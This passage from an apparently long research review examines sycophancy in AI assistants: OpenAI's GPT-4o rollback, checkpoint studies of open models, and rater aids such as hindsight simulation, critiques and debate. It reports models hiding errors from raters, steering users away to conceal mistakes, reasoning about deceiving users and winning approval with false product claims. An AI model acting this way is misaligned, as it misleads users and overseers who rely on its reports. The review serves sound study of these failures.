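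In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned instead to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. A user would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never suspect that a question about the weather was meant to hide an error. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them by training on the borderline cases that remained.

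Standard tests missed much of the damage. Two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a test for toxic language often gave the trained models about the same scores as the original, even when every simulated user had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users had rewarded it, the scores didn't differ at all. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect replies to the kinds of conversation they trained on, because general test questions may lack the cues that trigger the behavior. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the conversations.

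Written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers asked one of the trained models to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Some of this reasoning openly discussed whether to deceive people for their own benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers don't treat these passages as proof of intent.

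### New release rules and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said that behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, could now block a model's release even if the A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testers' judgment. It also said it would release some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

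In its first account of the update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but less with mistakes they never discover, such as crediting antibiotics for a cold that went away on its own. OpenAI did not say that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as one of the training rewards for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. On a fixed set of conversations designed to resemble real use, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The test of the April update had not measured sycophancy.

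The improvement is large, but OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a later GPT-4o rather than the version it had withdrawn. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test used the same grader as the training. If so, some of the gain could come from replies that suited the grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction but warns that training against obvious sycophancy could eventually teach models a kind that people don't notice. Something similar happened in the filtered booking conversations, but nobody has shown that it happened with GPT-5.

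OpenAI's later tests have focused on people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced measurements of emotional reliance and mental health, and reported that an October update developed with more than 170 experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), simulated users try to get the model to foster emotional reliance over a long conversation. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 85.7% for GPT-5.1 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4, and was 98.1% for GPT-5.5.

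For GPT-5.5, the company also took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It then estimated how often the model's replies would be deceptive or break the company's rules. This comes close to the inspection that Williams and colleagues recommend, and a developer could use the same method to look for sycophancy.

The GPT-5.5 card has no separate section on sycophancy, and neither do the health, hallucination and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Readers therefore can't track the August 2025 scores through to these models. Emotional reliance is a poor substitute measure, because a model can encourage a user to see friends and, in the same reply, agree that antibiotics cure colds.

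Gubailovsky's Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") reports on a Stanford study of how known weaknesses in language models in general have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

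## The stage at which sycophancy appears in three open models

OpenAI changed several things in GPT-4o at once and didn't publish the intermediate versions, so outsiders can't tell which change made the model sycophantic. Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used such checkpoints to test the usual explanation, that preference training makes assistants sycophantic. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

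The study covered three small models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model was pretrained on general text, then went through SFT and preference training. The preference training used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a variant of DPO for SmolLM3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a round of reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

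### Three benchmarks at four checkpoints

The first benchmark, SycEval, contains questions about mathematics and medicine. When the model answers correctly, GPT-5.5 writes an argument for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented study. The argument appears either after the model's answer or in a new conversation, just before the question. The score is the share of these arguments that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

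In the second benchmark, by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their opinions on philosophy, politics or language research, then ask the model to choose between two positions. The score is the percentage of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.

The third is ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' test of social sycophancy. Yang and colleagues averaged four of its measures: how often the model validates people who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance, validates Reddit users whom others judged to be at fault, and accepts a doubtful premise.

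| Benchmark and model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
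| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four others, by an average of 3.6 points, and left one unchanged. All three of OLMo 3's scores rose, while none of SmolLM3's did.

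The 92% figure slightly overstates how much sycophancy was already present after SFT, because a model that took sides at random would score 50% on the opinion questions. If we count only the part above 50%, SFT left Tülu 3 with 83% of its later lean toward the user. SFT did not always add sycophancy, since all three models scored lower on SycEval after SFT than after pretraining.

The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's score on the opinion questions rose by 11.7 points in the final training stage. Yang and colleagues don't identify the cause. This stage uses reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which seems unlikely to teach agreement, but it can include other rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes an AI judge's score as part of the reward for the model's reasoning version, though Yang and colleagues tested a different version.

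Some behaviors also changed much more than the averages did. When Reddit users were at fault, preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 avoided direct guidance by 18.1 points and the rate for Tülu 3 by 15.7 points. Yang and colleagues report this measure but leave it out of the ELEPHANT average. If they had averaged all seven of the benchmark's measures of this kind, Tülu 3 would have shown a rise of about 1.5 points instead of a small fall, and OLMo 3's rise would have been 1.2 points instead of 4.0. SmolLM3 improved on a separate test that required a verdict on the same posts. It cleared the person at fault 82% of the time before preference training and 54% afterwards, though it also failed to give a verdict more often.

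### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues examined the finished models' internal activity. They showed each model 450 opinion questions twice, once followed by an answer that agreed with the user and once by an answer that didn't. Since only the answer differed, the average difference in activity, called the "sycophancy direction", indicates what changes when an answer sides with the user. The researchers could then score any training example by how far it shifted the model's activity in that direction, with zero as the average for the training data.

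As a check, the direction was added to each model's activity while it wrote. SmolLM3's replies rose from 23 to 50 on a 100-point sycophancy scale, and Tülu 3's rose from 22 to 42. OLMo 3's barely changed, so its scores are less trustworthy.

SFT data and preference data had similar average sycophancy scores. The averages were equal for SmolLM3, higher for SFT data in Tülu 3, and higher for preference data in OLMo 3. But Tülu 3 was trained on 7 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and SmolLM3 on 43 times as many. If each SFT example and each preference pair adds about the same amount of sycophancy, most of it must come from SFT. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets.

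However, those datasets don't look especially sycophantic. OLMo 3's top dataset is school mathematics, including a problem about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may therefore partly measure a cheerful tone or similarity to the personal introductions in the opinion questions.

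Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages. A model learns to imitate every answer in SFT, but in preference training it learns from the difference between two answers, so a habit that both share has little effect and a small but consistent difference can have a large one. In *Olmo 3*, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the reasoning version's average score on tests of ability from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9.

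The difference between chosen and rejected answers is therefore the more relevant measure, and by that measure the preference data did favor sycophancy, even though the benchmark scores often did not rise. In all three families, chosen answers scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher along the sycophancy direction than rejected ones. For comparison, the average SFT example scored 0.014 to 0.052 above the average for all training data.

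### Preference data without human choices

None of the three models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* learned mainly from human choices, although the title suggests that the study clears human raters. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, according to the developers' report, *Tulu 3* (2024). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) explains that the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

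That paper also proposes a cheaper method that needs no judge. A larger model and a smaller one answer the same prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as the better one. OLMo 3's developers made 125,000 pairs this way, using Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from artificial conversations. SmolLM3's data combined Tülu 3's pairs with others from the same two Qwen3 models.

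The benchmark results therefore show the effect of labels based on AI judgments and model size, but can't show how the choices of hh-rlhf's crowdworkers or Arena's voters would have affected the same models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favored agreeable answers more than people did.

As a first look at human choices, Yang and colleagues scored about 1,000 pairs of human-written replies from Reddit. The replies that users preferred scored 0.006 to 0.010 higher along the sycophancy direction, at most half the gap in each model's own preference data. They scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. This suggests a weak preference for sycophancy, but no model in the study trained on these pairs.

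### A larger rise in the same model

Another study of OLMo 3 found that preference training mattered much more. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer, then objected to the correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, while Tülu 3's rate fell slightly.

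The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. The larger Qwen3 model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on pairs of answers from these two models, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were marked as preferred, it gave in 0.6% of the time. They repeated the training with 15 pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about 76% of the variation in the results.

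An auditor would have found almost nothing to flag in the pairs. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers did as the user asked. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Under Shapira and colleagues' conditions for amplification, such labels should have made agreement rarer. OLMo 3 apparently learned to imitate the larger model in general, including its tendency to give in to users. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

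This supports Yang and colleagues' doubts that human preferences are the cause, but not their view that preference training plays a minor role. Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the label favors the truth in nearly every mixed pair.

### Why the measurements disagree

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of three open models on multiple-choice questions and found that two forms of sycophancy had different origins. After pretraining alone, every model deferred to claims that came with the question, as when a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and then asks what to take. Pretrained models seldom abandoned an answer when the user objected to it, but every model did so more often after later training.

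The second behavior was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at every stage in OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo 3. SycEval combines the two behaviors, because some of its challenges come before the question and others after the answer. Its score can therefore stay nearly level while one behavior grows and the other shrinks.

SycEval's challenges also always name a wrong answer, whereas Blank and colleagues' main test didn't. In Yao and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 abandoned even its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining when the challenge named an alternative. A test that names an alternative could therefore miss an increase in sycophancy that a simple "Are you sure?" would reveal.

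Some of the drop in SycEval scores after pretraining may reflect greater certainty rather than better judgment. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models much more certain of their answers, whether right or wrong. A more certain model changes its answer less often even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

Model size is a smaller problem for Yang and colleagues' argument than it first appears. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models, including some with 70 billion parameters. Most already gave in to users before SFT, and sycophancy typically changed by 11 percentage points, up or down, between the pretrained and final model. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply when the developers began adding instructions and answers late in pretraining.

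Besides the overall rate, Huang and Cai examined which of 240 short moral accounts each model gave way on. Pretrained models predicted this poorly. For the OLMo 3 model that Yang and colleagues tested, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining prediction error and the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Preference training can therefore change which users get a bad answer while leaving the average almost unchanged. Commercial assistants are much larger than these models and have had far more training after SFT, so the relative effect of each stage could differ for them.

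### Sycophancy inherited from synthetic answers

Human preferences could also enter during SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which had already undergone preference training, wrote many of the example answers. If human raters taught one model to flatter and a second model learned from its answers, the second would be sycophantic before it trained on any preference pairs. In a comparison of checkpoints, the habit would then appear to come from SFT, although it began with raters' choices.

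Blank and colleagues' experiments show that this kind of inheritance is possible. OLMo 3 gave in to objections more often after they used SFT to train it on only the chosen answers, including those from the larger Qwen3 model, though the increase was less than half of that from DPO. Qwen3-32B also wrote some of the answers used in SmolLM3's SFT.

Inheritance probably doesn't explain all of the sycophancy. The pretrained models already took the user's side on 71–72% of opinion questions, and people often agree with one another in ordinary writing. Sharma and colleagues also noted that some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning. None of these studies measured the inherited part, which a developer could do by training two copies of the same pretrained model on SFT answers to identical prompts, one copy on answers a model wrote before its preference training and the other on answers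 the same model wrote afterwards.

Yang and colleagues recommend selecting data against sycophancy at every stage, including pretraining, though they didn't test this. Blank and colleagues suggest pairing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, which could mean letting an AI judge choose from a large pool of models. Their results support this. When they trained OLMo 3 only on its GPT-judged pairs, its tendency to give in rose less than half as much as with the full dataset.

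### Agreement scores and convincing errors

The three benchmarks measure whether a model agrees, gives in or spares the user's feelings, but not how convincing its wrong answers are. Suppose a model endorses a user's plan to take antibiotics for a cold 30% of the time, both before and after preference training. Before training, it might just say that the plan sounds fine. Afterwards, it might cite an imaginary trial or leave out a fact that would make the user doubt the plan. Its sycophancy score would be the same, but it would have become more manipulative.

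Wen and colleagues' experiment, despite its flaws, shows that a model can gain approval while its accuracy barely changes, because raters accept more of its wrong answers. The increase in indirect replies to Reddit users who were at fault is a possible warning sign, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often mistake a neutral reply for approval. But an indirect reply can also be tactful, and the benchmark doesn't record how readers understood it.

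The published checkpoints would allow a direct test. Researchers could collect wrong answers to the same questions from the SFT and preference-trained versions of OLMo 3, give people enough time and sources to check the answers, and ask which ones they believe. If people believed more of the preference-trained version's wrong answers, preference training would have made the model more misleading, even where its sycophancy score had not changed. Researchers could then compare the usual AI-labeled pairs with pairs labeled by human raters to see whether the raters' choices were responsible.

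## Showing raters consequences and critiques before they judge

Giving people enough time and sources to check every answer is expensive in a single experiment, and far more expensive for a whole training set. Researchers have tried two cheaper kinds of help: telling raters what happened after a user followed each answer, and showing them criticism of the answers before they choose.

### What a rater can't see

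Raters often judge work that they saw only in part. For example, an assistant that searches the web or runs software does much of its work in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater guesses what happened from the visible part, estimates how good it was, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They found that training on such choices favors whatever looks best to the rater.

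In their main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The first piece always installs and adds 1 point. The second adds 10 points if it installs and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can leave any error message in the log or add a command that hides it.

Suppose the second installation works half the time, and the user loses 1 extra point if the assistant hides a failure. When the log shows only the first piece, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. The rater therefore values such a log at −2, the average of the two totals.

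| Assistant's approach | Total if it works | Total if it fails | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user, but training favors it because the rater overestimates it by 1.5 points. If the rater compares two failed installations, one hidden and one reported, the hidden failure looks 2 points better, so by the formula it would win 88% of the time. With full information, the reported failure would win 73% of the time.

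Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. More suspicious raters would prevent it here, because they would prefer the honest behavior if they thought a silent log hid a failure more than five times in six. But suspicion can also distort training. If the second installation had only a 10% chance of working, the assistant should stop after the first piece and earn 1 point. A rater who was 90% sure that silence meant a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4 points. Training would then favor attempting the installation openly, which is worth −2.5 points on average but which the rater would not undervalue.

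In another example, a successful installation produces no message, and a distrustful rater assumes the assistant skipped it. Training then favors a long log proving that the installation succeeded, although the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call such behavior overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if training on partial information fails to produce the best behavior, the resulting behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof, which also covers DPO, assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same event always looks the same to the rater.

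A developer could try to correct for what raters didn't see. In three of four simulated cases, a reward model built with the rater's exact beliefs led to the best behavior. It failed in the case in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log with or without the command that hides errors, so a developer can't tell from the rater's choices which version the rater would prefer. In practice, developers don't know raters' exact beliefs, so it is usually simpler to show raters more. As a compromise, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive judgments based on full information with many cheap ones based on less.

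### Judging after the outcome

The analysis leaves out that an assistant can also change raters' beliefs by what it tells them. The assistant does this in Answer A when it promises that the antibiotics will make the user well in a couple of days.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. To decide which answer is more helpful, a rater has to predict what will happen to someone who follows each one, and the answers themselves influence that prediction. An answer can therefore win by leading to a better outcome or by making the rater expect one. Training that rewards immediate approval encourages both, and the second is often easier.

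Their remedy is to have a language model simulate the consequences of the assistant's advice and to show them to the rater before the rater chooses. A user, real or simulated, first acts on the advice, and the simulator then predicts what happens. The simulator can make mistakes, but its instructions can leave out the conversation, so that the assistant can influence the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do and not by sounding optimistic.

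Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a chatbot for an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. In the ordinary version, the rater compares two chatbots right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, the rater first learns whether the purchased product has the required feature.

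The researchers scored each purchase by what they call true utility. A product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product's score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a $1,860 television scores 0.77 if the cheapest suitable one was $1,438.

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge, making the choices used for training and simulating the outcomes. A small Llama 2 model trained by reinforcement learning on immediate choices received a nearly perfect satisfaction rating, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight, true utility was +0.18. With DPO, true utility was −0.51 for immediate choices and +0.18 for hindsight. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate choices recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product list didn't specify its resolution.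 The model trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which had 8K resolution.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two Llama 3 models, each trained by DPO on one of the two kinds of choices. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

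| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to reject the model that misled its customers. An A/B test of immediate approval, like the one OpenAI ran before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, could miss this kind of harm for the same reason.

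This is good evidence that changing what the judge knows can make a trained model less manipulative, at least in a simple setting. The chatbot won approval with false claims that customers couldn't check, and it did so less when the judge learned the outcome. But the training used no human choices. The human study was also fairly artificial, since participants were assigned a requirement, picked from a few set questions and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance.

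The effect on sycophancy was small. A separate test measured how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower scores are better. The original Llama 3 scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate choices scored 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.667.

The hindsight version also misled a customer in a way that the simulated outcome would not reveal. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the list included suitable ones at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 model and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the simulation would confirm that it had adjustable racks. Because the rater learned only about the purchased product, nothing showed that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the rater received all the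 information about the outcome, but few raters outside a simulated shop could have that information.

### Simulating the week after a cold

Suppose a rater sees a simulated week for each answer in the antibiotics pair. After A, the user takes the tablets, has an upset stomach for two days and is well on the seventh day. After B, the user rests and is also well on the seventh day. Comparing the two weeks shows that the tablets did not speed recovery and that A's promise was false. A rater who saw only the week after A might credit the antibiotics with the recovery, as the user would. A paired comparison is better than a single rating here because the second outcome shows what would have happened without the tablets.

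One simulated week for each answer may not be enough. If the tablets upset one user in ten (an invented figure), nine simulations out of ten would show no side effect. Even with ten simulations, there is about a 35% chance that none would show it. They would be even less likely to include the rare case in which the illness isn't a cold and A delays a visit to the doctor. Developers could instead show raters how often each outcome occurs, but most people find a percentage less vivid than a story about someone who recovered.

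A simulation can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues calculate how much it could miss. Suppose each day counts for γ times as much as the day before, and the best and worst possible days differ by d points. After n simulated days, the remaining consequences can change the comparison by at most:

γⁿ × d / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and d at 1, the whole future can make a difference of up to 10 points. A rater who sees a simulated week misses up to 4.8 of those points, and one who sees a month misses up to 0.4. In the antibiotics example, the week ends just after the user learns the wrong lesson. A longer simulation might show the user taking leftover tablets for the next cold.

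The greater danger is a simulator that repeats the user's misconception. If it predicted that antibiotics would cure the cold in two days, the rater would see A's false promise come true in the simulation. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, the small chatbot's own underlying model. True utility after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so the method can tolerate some errors. But in that test, a product list settled whether a television had 8K resolution. Medical advice has no such list, and many simulations that repeat one false belief would push every label in the same direction.

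The method avoids the expense and ethical problems of letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice, but it needs more computation than ordinary labeling. Generating 11,000 comparisons for one shop-like task took more than two days, and running the judge alone required four graphics processors. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For many conversations, such as one about a family quarrel, a simulator would have to predict how several people would react.

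### Critiques written by models

Hindsight is less useful when a fault has no visible consequence. For example, a user may never find out that an answer cited a made-up trial. A critique points out the fault directly, and checking a specific criticism is usually easier than finding the problem unaided.

An early test from OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), asked people to find flaws in short summaries, each about one aspect of a longer text. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries the model itself had written, people working alone found a flaw in 54%, while those with critiques found one in 78% and gave lower ratings.

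People can list more flaws because a model's critiques convince them of imaginary ones, so Saunders and colleagues also used deliberately misleading summaries. The writers of these summaries had hidden a flaw in each one and recorded what it was. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers judged a similar share of all criticisms valid in both conditions, 73% without critiques and 71% with them. The critiques helped, but people who had them still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

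The results for paired comparisons were less encouraging. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving raters critiques while they chose between two answers, and had treated the verdict of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people improved the raters' accuracy. Critiques written by the model made raters faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, and the team dropped the experiment. The test was also hard for a critic to pass, because a rater who caught an error with the critic's help would be marked wrong if all five people had missed it.

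Two years later, OpenAI tested a stronger critic on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a model called CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they wouldn't favor a critique just because it sounded thorough.

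Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs, even though the contractors typically took about 50 minutes per answer and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant programming tools. More time would have helped Wen and colleagues' hurried raters to read their passages, but it can't replace knowledge that a rater lacks. It is also expensive, since reviewing 10,000 pairs at 50 minutes per answer would take almost 17,000 hours.

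McAleese and colleagues next ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases they decided that the critique had found a serious fault. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, so part of the gap may reflect its ability to find bad answers rather than its help in judging them. Either would be useful to a developer, since both lead to corrected labels.

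CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. People who edited its critiques removed some of the false claims and still caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs and more invented ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

An invented fault matters most when the critic attributes it to the better answer. Suppose that raters working alone choose the correction in 60 of 100 mixed pairs. A critic shows them the error in 25 of the other 40, but its false complaints turn them against the correction in 10 of the original 60. Raters now choose the correction 75 times instead of 60. But if all ten false complaints concern antibiotics, the reward model will learn the wrong preference on that subject. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could add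 consistent biases of its own while removing human ones.

Even an accurate critique helps only raters who didn't know about the problem. It would alert someone who had mistaken A's confidence for expertise, but it wouldn't change the mind of a rater who knows A is wrong and rejects B for being preachy. Models may also leave out faults they can detect. When Saunders and colleagues tested models on summaries, the models were better at recognizing a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and the gap was no smaller for larger models.

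Neither OpenAI study trained an assistant on the improved labels. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare assistants trained with and without critiques for the raters, but they considered it too expensive. They assumed that raters who catch more errors will produce a better assistant. That is plausible, but a model could still learn to make errors that the critic overlooks.

### Two models that argue for different answers

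A rater who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge a critique of it either. In a debate, a second model can respond to the first one's claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, both with access to the story, defended one answer each for three rounds, and then the judge chose between the answers.

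For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. They did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds. After a debate, judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could train on those verdicts and send the other questions to experts. Discarding the other questions instead would leave the reward model with few difficult examples.

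Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive through best-of-N selection, in which a model generates several arguments and another model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. With a single adviser, this made judges less accurate, because advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. In debates, it made judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more. These results come from AI judges, and the researchers tested people only with the most persuasive debaters.

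Persuasive advisers are a greater concern in 2026 than they were then, because Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI more persuasive than elite debaters. Raters who get a single AI helper may therefore be swayed by a persuasive critique instead of a persuasive answer.

An ordinary comparison between A and B is like a debate that stops after the opening statements. B explains why antibiotics won't help, but nobody has to defend A against that explanation. If A's defender had to produce evidence that the tablets work on colds, B's defender could challenge it. Unlike an ordinary pair of answers, a debate also guarantees that somebody argues for the other side.

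Debaters in the experiment could use a tool that marked quotations as verified if they matched the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a debater could make up a version of events in which the wrong answer was right. A debate about medicine would need a similar way to check claims against trusted sources, or the debater who was better at making things up might win. Debate also suits questions with one right answer better than requests for comfort or advice, where the best reply may combine parts of both sides.

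The human part of the study took judges more than a thousand hours. It tested only their judging, so no model learned from the verdicts. The debaters already tended toward honesty because of earlier training, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with models that try to deceive.

### Checking whether the help works

A simple test could show whether a simulation, critique or debate improves raters' choices. Developers could ask raters to choose before and after seeing it, using some pairs with a known correct answer. On those pairs, the changed choices would show how often the help corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Developers should attach a false critique or a wrong simulation to some of them to measure how readily raters follow bad help. Raters might stick to their first choice to appear consistent, so a second group should see the help from the start.

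Measuring the effect on training would require a larger experiment. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same pairs, the first with labels from unassisted raters and the second with labels from assisted raters. If new, unassisted raters accepted fewer wrong answers from the second model, and it was at least as accurate as the first, the help would have reduced manipulation as well as labeling errors. Liang and colleagues' shopping study comes closest to this design, but it used an AI judge instead of raters.

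## Replacing raters' choices with an AI judge and written criteria

Simulations and critiques give raters more information about two answers, but raters still have to decide what makes one better. A developer can decide this in advance by writing down what a good answer must and must not do, then having a person or an AI judge check each answer against the list. For the antibiotics question, one item might be whether the answer explains that antibiotics don't treat colds. A rater who finds B preachy might still prefer A, but would have to mark A as failing that item.

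### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind tried a version of this with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not pretending to have a body. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers used these verdicts to train a reward model that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule.

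Sparrow's rules supplemented raters' choices. Other raters still picked the best of several answers, and the training reward combined both kinds of judgment. With training on choices alone, people liked the answers more, but the model broke more rules. When people tried to make the final version of Sparrow break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

None of Sparrow's rules mentioned flattery or manipulation. The closest one prohibited building a relationship with the user. Another prohibited medical advice but allowed general discussion of medicine. Answer A breaks that rule by calling the tablets a sensible plan. But training did not make Sparrow break the rule less often, perhaps because it often found convincing search results to support its medical answers. A third rule prohibited obviously false statements, but a rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds wouldn't think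 that A broke it.

### Written criteria in current training

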